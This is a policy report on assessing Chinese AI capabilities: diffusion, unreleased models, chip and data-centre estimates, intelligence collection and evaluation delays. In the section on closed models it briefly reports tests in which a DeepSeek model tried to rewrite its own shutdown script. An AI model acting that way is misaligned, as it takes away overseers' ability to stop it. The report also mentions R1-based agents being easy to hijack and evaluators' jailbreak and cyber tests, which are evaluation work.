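Jeff Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, argues that spreading AI through the economy matters more for national power than having the best model. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied how countries gained from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which can improve almost every industry. The country that benefited most was often not the leading inventor. Around 1900, Germany led in important parts of chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead largely by spreading machine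 production across many industries, helped by its large supply of ordinary engineers.

This takes decades, because companies have to reorganise their work around the new technology. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding says he verified slow timelines for more than ten such technologies. When armies adopted electricity, the main gains came gradually, in communication, transport and logistics, and armies gained little from spectacular new weapons. His modern example is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they had to spend every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and their main job became designing the conditions in which agents could be useful. Ding asks how long similar changes would take across an entire economy or army.

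He also sees a "diffusion deficit" in China, which he considers much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. China has strong cloud companies, but its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. He finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and people efficiently between civilian and military industry, despite its official policy of fusing the two.

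Ding was answering a May 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that armed forces could field new AI abilities "in weeks, not years". If he is right, policy-makers could infer little about Chinese power in the next few years from a Chinese model reaching the frontier. The case for export controls would also be weaker, because their drawbacks, such as a stronger Chinese chip industry, would have time to catch up with their benefits.

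The 85 percent rise in users in a year doesn't look like slow diffusion. Chan argues that China's strategy of putting adoption first is working. He points to the government's programmes for using AI in manufacturing, health care and public services, and to developers from Japan to Africa who build on Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models. Remler adds that in March 2026 millions of Chinese users connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, to models such as Qwen to automate everyday tasks.

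Both sides may be right, because they mostly measure different things. A person can start using a chatbot in a minute, and the 499 million users show that Chinese consumers did so very quickly. Ding is concerned with whether companies change how they work, and a monthly user count is poor evidence of that. His cloud figure isn't conclusive either, because it describes an earlier technology, and the gap might not carry over to AI that staff get through a phone or app they already use. Figures on output per worker at Chinese firms after they adopt AI would be more persuasive than either measure.

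Another objection, from a reader's comment on Ding's article, is that Ding gives too little weight to the chance of AI improving very fast, including by helping to build better AI. Unlike electricity, which could not redesign factories, AI may be able to do part of the reorganising itself. Ding acknowledges that AI could differ from earlier technologies in this way but thinks OpenAI's experience points to slow change.

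For some uses of AI, diffusion through Chinese hospitals and factories hardly matters. One capable group with a good model can carry out a cyber attack, a targeted propaganda campaign or some surveillance. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that when Mozilla tested Firefox with Anthropic's Mythos, many of its systems turned out to be relatively well protected.

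Small hospitals, however, lack Mozilla's skilled security staff. A single hacker can put a new attack tool to use, but defence works only if thousands of organisations adopt better tools and install the fixes. So although slow diffusion is reassuring about China's economy and army, it is worrying for network defence, including in the countries that Chinese hackers might attack.

### Indicators worth following

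An analyst with limited time should look for evidence that people return to the system, pay for it, keep using it after discounts end and trust it with important tasks.

Retention, the share of people who started in one month and were still active three months later, is the most informative measure of repeated use. Companies know their retention rates but seldom publish them, so the usual substitute is uses per person. This figure can mislead when applied to agents, because a program stuck in a loop also generates many uses.

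For paid use, renewals are better evidence than first purchases. A customer can fund the first year from a special budget for experiments, but by the second year someone has usually had to justify the cost. Analysts should exclude free credits and free tiers. For open-weight models, they should add what customers spend on servers and outside hosting, which the developer's revenue doesn't include.

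Measuring how much use continues after a subsidy ends requires figures from before the promotion, at its peak and at least three months later, as in the calculation for Qwen. Comparing the product with a rival over the same period also helps, because growth in the whole market could otherwise be mistaken for loyalty. The same method works for free offers on OpenRouter and for government grants to companies for adopting AI.

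Use in work where failure has serious consequences is the strongest evidence of a model's quality, and the hardest to find. Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, according to Chan. This is stronger evidence than a large number of downloads, because a bad answer can lose Airbnb a customer. The evidence would be stronger still if a hospital or power company let a model act without checking every result, especially if it had retired the old system. Analysts can look for such cases in audits, insurance terms, accident reports and repeat contracts for the same product. They should also ask whether management was pressured to use the model, since a state firm under orders may keep using a tool that its staff dislike.

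Remler recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a report on China's AI ecosystem every six months. The report could track these four indicators using fixed definitions, preferably with no readings taken in February.

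## Indirect evidence about systems outsiders cannot test

Outside tests, lag estimates and records of use all require a system that people outside the company can reach, and some of the most important systems are out of their reach. Companies keep some models for their own staff and sell others only to approved customers, and armed forces run theirs on secret networks. To judge such systems, a foreign government has to rely on spies or on indirect evidence, such as chip sales, the size of data centres and developers' own statements.

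### Models that companies keep to themselves

Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt the companies can release these models safely. The November Axios story, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources.

There is public evidence of some of this hidden ability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Any competent mathematician can check a proof, so these results show the minimum that the unreleased models can do in mathematics. They are a poor guide to what the same models can do in chemistry or hacking.

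It is harder to tell how far ahead the hidden models are overall. In August, Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that it was a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. That is a more modest description than Mills's sources gave three months later, though they may have meant newer models. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that American law mostly doesn't require companies to disclose the difference between their internal and public models.

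Comparisons of released models can therefore misstate the distance between two countries in either direction:

real gap = gap between released models + American hidden lead − Chinese hidden lead

A country's hidden lead is how far its best internal model is ahead of its best public one. Suppose the best public American model is 8 points ahead of the best public Chinese one on Epoch AI's index, where the top score has been rising by about 14 points a year. If American companies' internal models are 7 points ahead of their public ones and Chinese companies' are 1 point ahead, the real gap is 14 points, or about a year of progress. If the hidden leads are reversed, the real gap is 2 points.

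The first case seems more likely, because the American companies have more computing power and detailed reports describe what they are holding back. But outsiders know very little about what Chinese companies have not released. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, said it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good" in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. He was warning Americans against arrogance and offered no evidence that such models exist.

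Whether the hidden leads matter depends on what a government is worried about. Criminals can't use a model that Anthropic keeps for internal use, so released models are the right ones to compare when judging what criminals can do this year. Internal models matter more for forecasts, because the companies already use them to build the next models.

### Closed models and military systems

Foreign evaluators may be unable to test a model even when it is on sale. Anthropic first offered Mythos to about 40 organisations and later added 150, according to a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, *Anthropic发布最强模型Mythos 宣称太危险仅对部分机构开放授权* (2026). The writer complained that even British banks needed approval from both Anthropic and the American government.

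China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026) reports that in June the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then later lifted the restriction. According to *Chinese and Japanese companies launch AI models* (2026), one Japanese and one Chinese company launched cybersecurity models two weeks after the order and claimed that the models matched Anthropic's. Foreign evaluators who had lost access to Anthropic's models could not run the comparison themselves.

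Having an account doesn't always allow an evaluator to test a system. A developer's terms of service may forbid hacking tests or attempts to get around safeguards, and an evaluator who runs them anyway can lose the account halfway through. The developer can also change a hosted model without telling anyone, so a second evaluator may not be testing the same system as the first.

A provider's filters also affect the test results of a hosted model. In tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the filters and 12 percent of the time with them, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). An evaluator with access only to the filtered service would have seen only the lower rate.

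Military systems are even harder to evaluate. Procurement notices show what an army wants to buy, and if the army started from an open-weight model, a foreign laboratory can test that model. But the finished system's performance also depends on secret data, sensors and weapons, and on how well soldiers use it.

### China's move towards closed models

Chinese developers are keeping more of their best models closed. In spring 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted services, and Zhipu kept GLM-5-Turbo closed. Tencent and Baidu also kept their main models closed. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the change to Chinese laboratories having far less funding than American ones and needing paying customers. Alibaba later kept Qwen3.7-Max closed too, which was then the most capable Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, according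 to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

ChinaTalk's headline was too sweeping. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 a few months later, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3. Baidu gave up its closed strategy in 2025 and began publishing weights, as Meinhardt and colleagues note, but then kept its newer ERNIE 5.0 closed.

The Chinese government may also restrict releases. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reports that in July officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The talks suggest that officials thought the unreleased models were worth protecting, but this isn't evidence of how good the models were.

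In October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026). Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters.

*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. If the draft became law in that form, foreign evaluators could still pay to test a large Chinese model, but they might no longer be able to download it and remove the filters. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness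 against control, noting that Xi Jinping both praised open source and called for "security and controllability" in a July speech.

DeepSeek adopted its own rules on 3 December. It now approves hosted release and open-weight release separately, and rates each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Rating | How the model compares in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
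|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Risk analysis, tests without filters and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin below critical thresholds |

If DeepSeek follows these rules, it will tend to withhold the models that foreign governments most want to examine. Tests of downloadable models would then understate what DeepSeek can do, and the error would grow as its models improved.

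The best-known unreleased Chinese model is one that ByteDance was reportedly training in August. It has as many as 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources. A model that large would show that ByteDance is ambitious and has a lot of chips, but not how good the model will be, because performance also depends on things other than size.

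### Counting chips

Analysts can estimate computing power better than other inputs because chips are physical goods that companies have to make, sell and install. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by the German think tank MERICS, reports that in 2024 Nvidia sold more than 1 million H20 chips in China and Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips. The H20 was the most advanced AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell there.

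An analyst can estimate computing capacity from sales by multiplying the number of chips by their speed. The table uses Nvidia's rating for the H20 and, by assumption, the speed of the 910B for all of Huawei's chips. MERICS considers the 910B roughly equal on paper to Nvidia's older A100. The last column gives the equivalent number of H800s, the chips DeepSeek used to train V3.

| Chip | Number sold in 2024 | Operations per second (16-bit) | Equivalent in H800s |
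|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | 148 trillion | 150,000 |
| Huawei | 200,000 | 312 trillion | 63,000 |
| Total | 1.2 million | | 213,000 |

Nvidia sold five times as many chips as Huawei but only a little more than twice as much computing power.

MERICS gives no margin of error for the sales figures. Huawei's chips crashed often and had immature software, and if they delivered half their rated speed, the total would fall to about 180,000. An Nvidia H100 is nearly seven times as fast as an H20, so 100,000 smuggled H100s would raise the total to about 310,000 while adding only 8 percent to the number of chips. The calculation also leaves out chips that Chinese companies bought before 2024 or rented in other countries.

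The estimate also depends on what the chips are used for, which a single figure for "China's computing power" does not show. Training speed depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, but the speed of answering users often depends on how fast it reads its memory. The H20 reads memory slightly faster than the H800, so a million H20s may be more useful than a million H800s for serving users, although they match only 150,000 H800s for training.

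Analysts can check sales against production, but this method can mislead. At the time of the MERICS report, SMIC was the only Chinese company that could make advanced 7-nanometre chips, and Huawei had access to up to 70 percent of that capacity. Huawei's 910C consists of two 910B chips packaged together, so the same factory output yields half as many 910Cs as 910Bs. A count based on SMIC's factories would also miss any chips Huawei got from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. MERICS mentions credible rumours that Huawei had obtained such chips in violation of American controls.

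### Data centres from above

Fist and colleagues suggest tracking foreign computing power with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of the chip supply chain. Satellites can photograph buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations. Infrared sensors help show whether a site is running, because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat.

A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. If each H800 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. The same site would do less computing with Chinese equipment, since MERICS reports that some Chinese machines rival Nvidia's performance only by using many more chips and much more power. An analyst who knows the power supply exactly can therefore still badly misjudge the site's computing capacity by assuming the wrong chip.

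A large substation may also serve a half-empty building whose owner is waiting for chips. Electricity records would show this, if the analyst could get them. But the analyst can't easily tell from images or electricity records whether the chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

### Why inputs are a limit and not a result

DeepSeek's V3 shows what even perfect knowledge of a laboratory's chips would leave out. Suppose a foreign agency had known in 2024 that the company would train V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 54 days. At the chips' rated 16-bit speed, the most computation they could have done is

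2,048 × 990 trillion × 4.7 million seconds ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations

or twice that with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek's reported training run is well within this limit.

The agency might then have compared the limit with the computation used to train Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open-weight models of 2024. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Meta used 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, at least twice what DeepSeek's cluster could have done. DeepSeek reported that V3's base model beat Llama's on most of its tests with less than a tenth of the computation. V3 needed less mainly because it uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. From the comparison alone, the agency could easily have concluded that DeepSeek could not match Llama.

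The agency would have been wrong to assume that DeepSeek needed as much computing power as Meta for the same result. It is just as easy to overestimate a company with a huge cluster, which may waste much of it on failed experiments. Luong credits China's open exchange of models and methods with helping its laboratories work close to the frontier despite a serious shortage of computing power. If Luong is right, counting one company's chips also leaves out what it learned from experiments that others ran.

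Chip counts are more useful for judging scale. Better methods reduce the computing needed for each answer, but a service with hundreds of millions of users or a company running thousands of research agents at once still needs a lot of chips. A government might reasonably conclude from a chip shortage that a rival will struggle to deploy its best model widely, but it would be much riskier to conclude that the rival can't build such a model.

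### Money, people and papers

Investment provides similar evidence. ChinaTalk notes that the Japanese investor Masayoshi Son has put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors have put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI, and about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu. These figures support the view that American laboratories can afford more chips and experiments than Chinese ones.

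Investment figures leave out much of what Chinese companies can spend. Alibaba and ByteDance can fund AI from their other businesses' profits. MERICS found that local governments typically covered 20 to 50 percent of start-ups' computing costs with vouchers, and that electricity was cheap and subsidised. Most state support went to chipmaking, including a 340 billion yuan fund announced in 2024. That money may not help AI laboratories for years, and may never help them if the factories fail.

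Research papers can reveal a good method before it produces a famous model. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, close observers had followed DeepSeek's early work, and AI scientists around the world knew some of its methods. Its success in January 2025 still surprised people in the wider American debate, partly because they had not read what was already public.

This source is getting weaker as laboratories publish less. Fist and colleagues recall that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail as recently as 2020. A laboratory that stops publishing on a subject may have given up on it or may have found something valuable.

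Job advertisements can show which chips a company uses or what kind of system it is building, and a wave of staff departures can signal trouble. The number of researchers used to be a fair guide to how much research a laboratory could do. As AI systems take over more of that work, a small team with many chips may do more than a large one without them.

### What Chinese developers say about themselves

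Developers know their own unreleased models better than anyone, but they have reasons to slant what they report. Even when DeepSeek admitted that V4 trailed the best models, it estimated a smaller lag than CAISI did.

Admissions of weakness may become less informative. Under the draft export rules, a Chinese company could face restrictions if its model has world-leading capabilities, so calling it second-best could help the company sell or publish it abroad. DeepSeek's new policy creates a similar incentive, because a lower rating makes it easier to release the weights, and the ratings depend on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek promises to state in future model descriptions which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. Analysts could compare those statements with outside tests to learn whether the company tends to rate itself too low.

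A company that needs investors or customers has the opposite incentive. In December MiniMax said that its new M4 model could break published cryptographic schemes that had no publicly known breaks, and could chain software flaws together to attack MiniMax's own systems. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a story in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company left some capabilities out of the public version and would offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. Foreign evaluators therefore can't test the capabilities that make the claim alarming. MiniMax could support its claim by publishing one of the cryptographic breaks, which experts could check without access to the model.

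### The case for joint intelligence collection

In an August 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and colleagues propose that American intelligence agencies fill these gaps through a joint organisation for Chinese technology. The NSA, which intercepts communications, the CIA, which recruits human sources, and the FBI, which hunts foreign spies, would set it up with common leadership, a single location and shared computer systems.

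Its targets would include Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, lead researchers, chip companies and the laboratories' own computer systems. Analysts would see the raw intercepts and reports from human sources, and the agencies would hire private AI specialists to help interpret them. The agencies would mainly warn when Chinese AI development poses an imminent risk, when companies are evading chip controls and when developers are breaking their safety commitments. They would also look for large undeclared data centres, much as they track nuclear material to support international inspectors.

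An intercepted internal test report could show what an unreleased model can do, which a count of chips or buildings cannot. Joint work between agencies also makes sense because each has only some of the evidence. For example, an intercepted message about a delayed training run is more useful to an analyst who also knows from a human source that a shipment of smuggled chips failed to arrive. Intelligence will matter more if Chinese laboratories withhold more of their best models, because public evidence will then be weakest when the models are most dangerous.

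The biggest drawback of secret evidence is that outsiders can't check it. When CAISI publishes a table of scores, a critic can object to the choice of tests or the settings. A minister who receives a classified estimate of "four months behind" may not learn whether it comes from a test report or one engineer's boast. Officials who want tighter export controls can also release the alarming findings and keep the reassuring ones secret. Hiring specialists from AI companies would improve the analysis, but some of them might return to employers who gain from a frightening conclusion.

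A rival may also plant false evidence. Fist and colleagues recommend that American agencies and companies work together to mislead industrial spies, and Chinese laboratories could do the same. A laboratory might leave inflated scores on a server it expects the NSA to enter, to make export controls look futile, or hide good results to avoid provoking tighter controls. Either would be easy, but faking the model itself is much harder. If agents obtained the weights or could query the model, their own tests would show at least what it could do, though theft on that scale would be a serious provocation.

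Agencies can limit the damage by recording the basis for each claim, keeping physical evidence separate from what people said, and having a second team argue that the source is lying. They could also write down what they expect an unreleased model to be able to do and, if the company later releases it, let cleared auditors compare those expectations with the results of public tests. This would give legislators some idea of how reliable the agencies are without exposing a source.

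Fist and colleagues also want to develop ways for rivals to check each other by agreement. One is a meter inside a data centre that records power use and other limited data, from which inspectors could infer what kind of work the chips are doing without seeing the model. These tools are immature, and by the report's estimate barely 50 people in the world work on them. They would also cover only the data centres a country had declared, so intelligence agencies would still have to look for the others.

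## How past assessments held up, and what waiting costs

Long before AI, governments sometimes underrated their rivals' technology and sometimes overrated it. Those mistakes are useful for testing the advice to wait for independent evidence, because waiting delays a government's response when a claim turns out to be true.

### Two Cold War errors

In July 1949, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. A few days later, an American weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive debris, and laboratory analysis showed that it came from a bomb. On 20 September, a CIA memorandum still gave 1953 as the most probable date. President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Analysts had based their estimates largely on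 how much uranium they thought the Soviets could get, and didn't know how much of the American design Soviet spies had stolen.

The "missile gap" was the opposite mistake. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Spy satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four. By then Kennedy had sped up America's missile programmes, partly because of the supposed gap, and they continued after it was disproved.

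Physical evidence settled both questions, but at very different speeds. The Americans had started flights to look for radioactive debris while they still thought a Soviet bomb was years away, so they had their answer within a month of the test. The missile question stayed open for three years because they could not photograph most of the Soviet Union until their satellites worked.

### DeepSeek R1

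Before 2025, American officials had often heard that China was far behind in AI. In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and the former chair of a national commission on AI, put the American lead at two or three years. By the end of that year, he was saying that China had caught up remarkably fast.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, which cut its market value by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. Much of the alarm was about the $5.6 million training cost of DeepSeek's V3 model, which DeepSeek had published a month earlier. Nvidia's shares recovered within months, and in July it became the first company worth $4 trillion.

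Mowshowitz blames the panic on several things that happened together. People compared the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American laboratories. DeepSeek's free app displayed the model's reasoning, which most users had never seen, and R1 came out just before a series of American releases. He thinks it was clear within two weeks that the American laboratories were still ahead, and estimates that DeepSeek was about eight months behind at the time. If he is right, earlier claims that the lead was two or three years and later claims that it had vanished were both badly wrong.

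CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September, 253 days after R1's release. Slow testing accounts for little of that delay, because the White House didn't tell CAISI to evaluate Chinese models until July. The finding that R1-based agents were easy to hijack would have been most useful in the spring, when companies were deciding whether to build on the model.

Other governments hadn't waited. Italy, Taiwan and Australia all restricted DeepSeek within about two weeks of R1's release, mainly over concerns about what happened to users' data. They would have learned little about data handling from a capability test, and they could lift the restrictions later if the concerns proved unfounded.

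### Kimi K3, day by day

Moonshot AI launched K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), made more modest claims than much of the coverage. The company wrote that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and listed "a noticeable gap in user experience" among the model's limitations.

Moonshot also published scores on 35 benchmarks, with notes on the settings and sources. Three were its own tests, and K3 didn't come first on any of them, so the company doesn't seem to have designed them to flatter its model. On DeepSWE, a coding test, K3 scored 67.5 percent in Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3 percent in the one used for the public leaderboard, so a favourable scaffold can't explain that result.

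More seriously, the blogger scaling01 pointed out that Moonshot's table had no tests of cyber, biology or chemistry and no serious mathematics, and that 24 of the 35 benchmarks covered vision or agent tasks. Yet on launch day, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) described "a Mythos-level model months ahead of schedule". Anthropic's Mythos was best known for hacking, and Moonshot had published no hacking scores. Gordon did warn that Moonshot's claims might not hold up, and reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

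K3's most widely reported success was its first place on Arena for building web interfaces. Its rating was 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 48 points means that voters would choose K3 over Fable 5 with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−48/400)) ≈ 0.57

K3 was ahead, but voters would still have preferred Fable's page 43 percent of the time.

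On Friday, 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third on its index with a score of 57, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The firm also calculated that K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, about half as much as Opus 4.8 ($1.80) but only a tenth less than GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) therefore exaggerated with the phrase "at a fraction of the cost".

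That day, Axios announced that China had erased the American lead. Google's shares had fallen 4.4 percent and Nvidia's over 2 percent after the launch, and technology shares dropped again on Friday, according to Mowshowitz. On Saturday, Ryan Fedasiuk claimed in "China has caught up in frontier AI" that the gap was down to weeks (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

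There was already good evidence against the claim that China had caught up. In early results from Epoch AI, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, in advanced mathematics. On the hardest level of the mathematics test, K3 got about 39 percent, while some American models got close to 90. scaling01 put K3's lag at about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months on Epoch's scale, so anyone who wanted to make the claim could cite a respectable index that nearly supported it.

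Few outsiders had used K3 much by then, because Moonshot lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. Mowshowitz collected two early security results. K3 scored close to GPT-5.5 on a private benchmark, but a security researcher found it worse than Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's company, on most of his team's tests. After the first weekend, an official could be fairly confident that K3 had not caught up overall but could say very little about how well it could hack.

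### The cyber assessment of 23 July

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment a week after K3's launch. K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). TechInformed says the benchmark gives credit for 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to taking control of the target. K3 earned all its points for earlier stages and never took control, so its score is not the share of flaws it could fully exploit.

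The assessment was narrow. All 41 ExploitBench tasks involved known flaws in one part of the Chrome browser, so they didn't measure whether K3 could find flaws by itself. The other test used a single simulated company network. NIST says the two institutes could run only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. The institutes didn't measure K3's ability in mathematics, biology or ordinary programming, or its resistance to hijacking.

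The results were therefore strong evidence against calling K3 a "Mythos-level" model, but they didn't measure whether it had caught up in other fields. They also didn't show that K3 was harmless. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even the low end of that range would be useful to an attacker who can retry, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

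UK AISI had said it would test K3 on its larger set of cyber tasks once the weights were public, but most of the results published since then concern newer models. Epoch AI found in October that open-weight models were still six to seven months behind in cyber, which fits the July assessment. But on 23 October, 99 days after K3's launch, Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model outscored even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. By December, K3.1 Pro had matched a June Anthropic model in UK AISI's tests.

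The joint assessment was right about K3, but within five months it was a poor guide to what Moonshot could do. Its tests measured only what K3's weights could do as released, and Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. Anyone who downloaded K3 could in principle have improved it too, though few groups can afford to train a model that large.

Some observers had suggested that K3 was weak at hacking because it had learned from the answers of Fable 5, which refuses most hacking requests. An official who believed this might have expected the weakness to last as long as the refusals did. K3.1 Pro's results suggest that this expectation would have been wrong, whatever explains K3's scores.

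### How long official assessments take

| Model | Released | Official assessment published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | December 2025 | 25 to 55 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 (cyber only) | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | about 30 |
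| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | December 2026 (cyber only) | about 40 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is probably among the models whose evaluations took weeks. CAISI tested it in April 2026, the month of its release, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI published its results in May.

Testing accounts for only part of the delay. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later. K3, a stronger model from Moonshot, came out during those nine days, before the public learned that GLM-5.2 had probably been the best open-weight model at its release.

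K3 was Moonshot's best model for only 99 days, so an assessment that took about a month, as GLM-5.2's did, would have been unavailable for almost a third of that time. The delay matters most when the weights are already public, because attackers can use the model while defenders wait to learn what it can do.

### The 72-hour proposal

In his June 2026 report for CNAS, Remler proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. Classified findings would go to American officials, and where appropriate to allies, within 96 hours. The rule would cover new model families and significant upgrades from seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. The department would announce in advance which developers and systems it planned to test, and its standard tests would cover at least hijacking,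 jailbreaks and censorship. Remler wants Congress to provide $10–20 million a year for this work alone, at least as much as CAISI's whole budget.

Remler mainly complains that the government held back finished work. By June the department had published three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after completing the evaluation. He argues that this left developers to give their own account of the models while American companies adopted them without any independent assessment. The R1 and GLM-5.2 cases support him, though nine days is much shorter than the delays he describes. He also complained that UK AISI's publications had never mentioned a Chinese model, but that was out of date within weeks.

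Publishing finished reports at once would be easy and have few drawbacks. Finishing the tests in 72 hours is much harder. With K3, for example, Moonshot planned to release the weights 11 days after the launch. Until then, an evaluator had to send its questions to a service Moonshot controlled, which could expose secret tests to the developer.

Rushed testers are also more likely to get the settings wrong. Moonshot AI warns that K3's output may become "highly unstable" if the software around it doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning at each step. A tester who missed this warning and used a standard scaffold could have found K3 much weaker than it was. Outside hosts misconfigure models often enough that in August Artificial Analysis launched an index of how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each host preserves.

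Such mistakes usually make a model look worse than it is, so a success in a quick test is more trustworthy than a failure. K3 completed one attack, which proved that it could do so under test conditions, and no later test could overturn that. It failed to take control in all 41 browser tasks, but this result was less conclusive because a better scaffold or a bigger budget might have changed it.

The 72-hour limit would suit the minimum tests on Remler's list, most of which are short exchanges or simple tasks that a computer can run and largely mark. Officials could publish early capability results as minimums and replace them as results from fuller tests came in. NIST did something similar for K3 by calling its results preliminary, explaining why the margin of error was wide and updating the page on 12 August.

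News coverage sometimes drops labels like these. The South China Morning Post's headline described K3 as "well behind" American rivals, which could easily have reassured someone whose small network K3 was able to attack.

### When to act before confirmation

Whether to wait depends on what a mistake would cost in each direction. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *H* the harm that a government avoids by acting now instead of waiting, and *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm. It should act before confirmation if

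*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model can break into hospital networks. Acting early would prevent 10 units of harm if it can and cause 1 unit if it can't. The expected harm prevented is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the expected harm caused is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the government should act, even though the model probably can't break in.

Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability that justifies acting:

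*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

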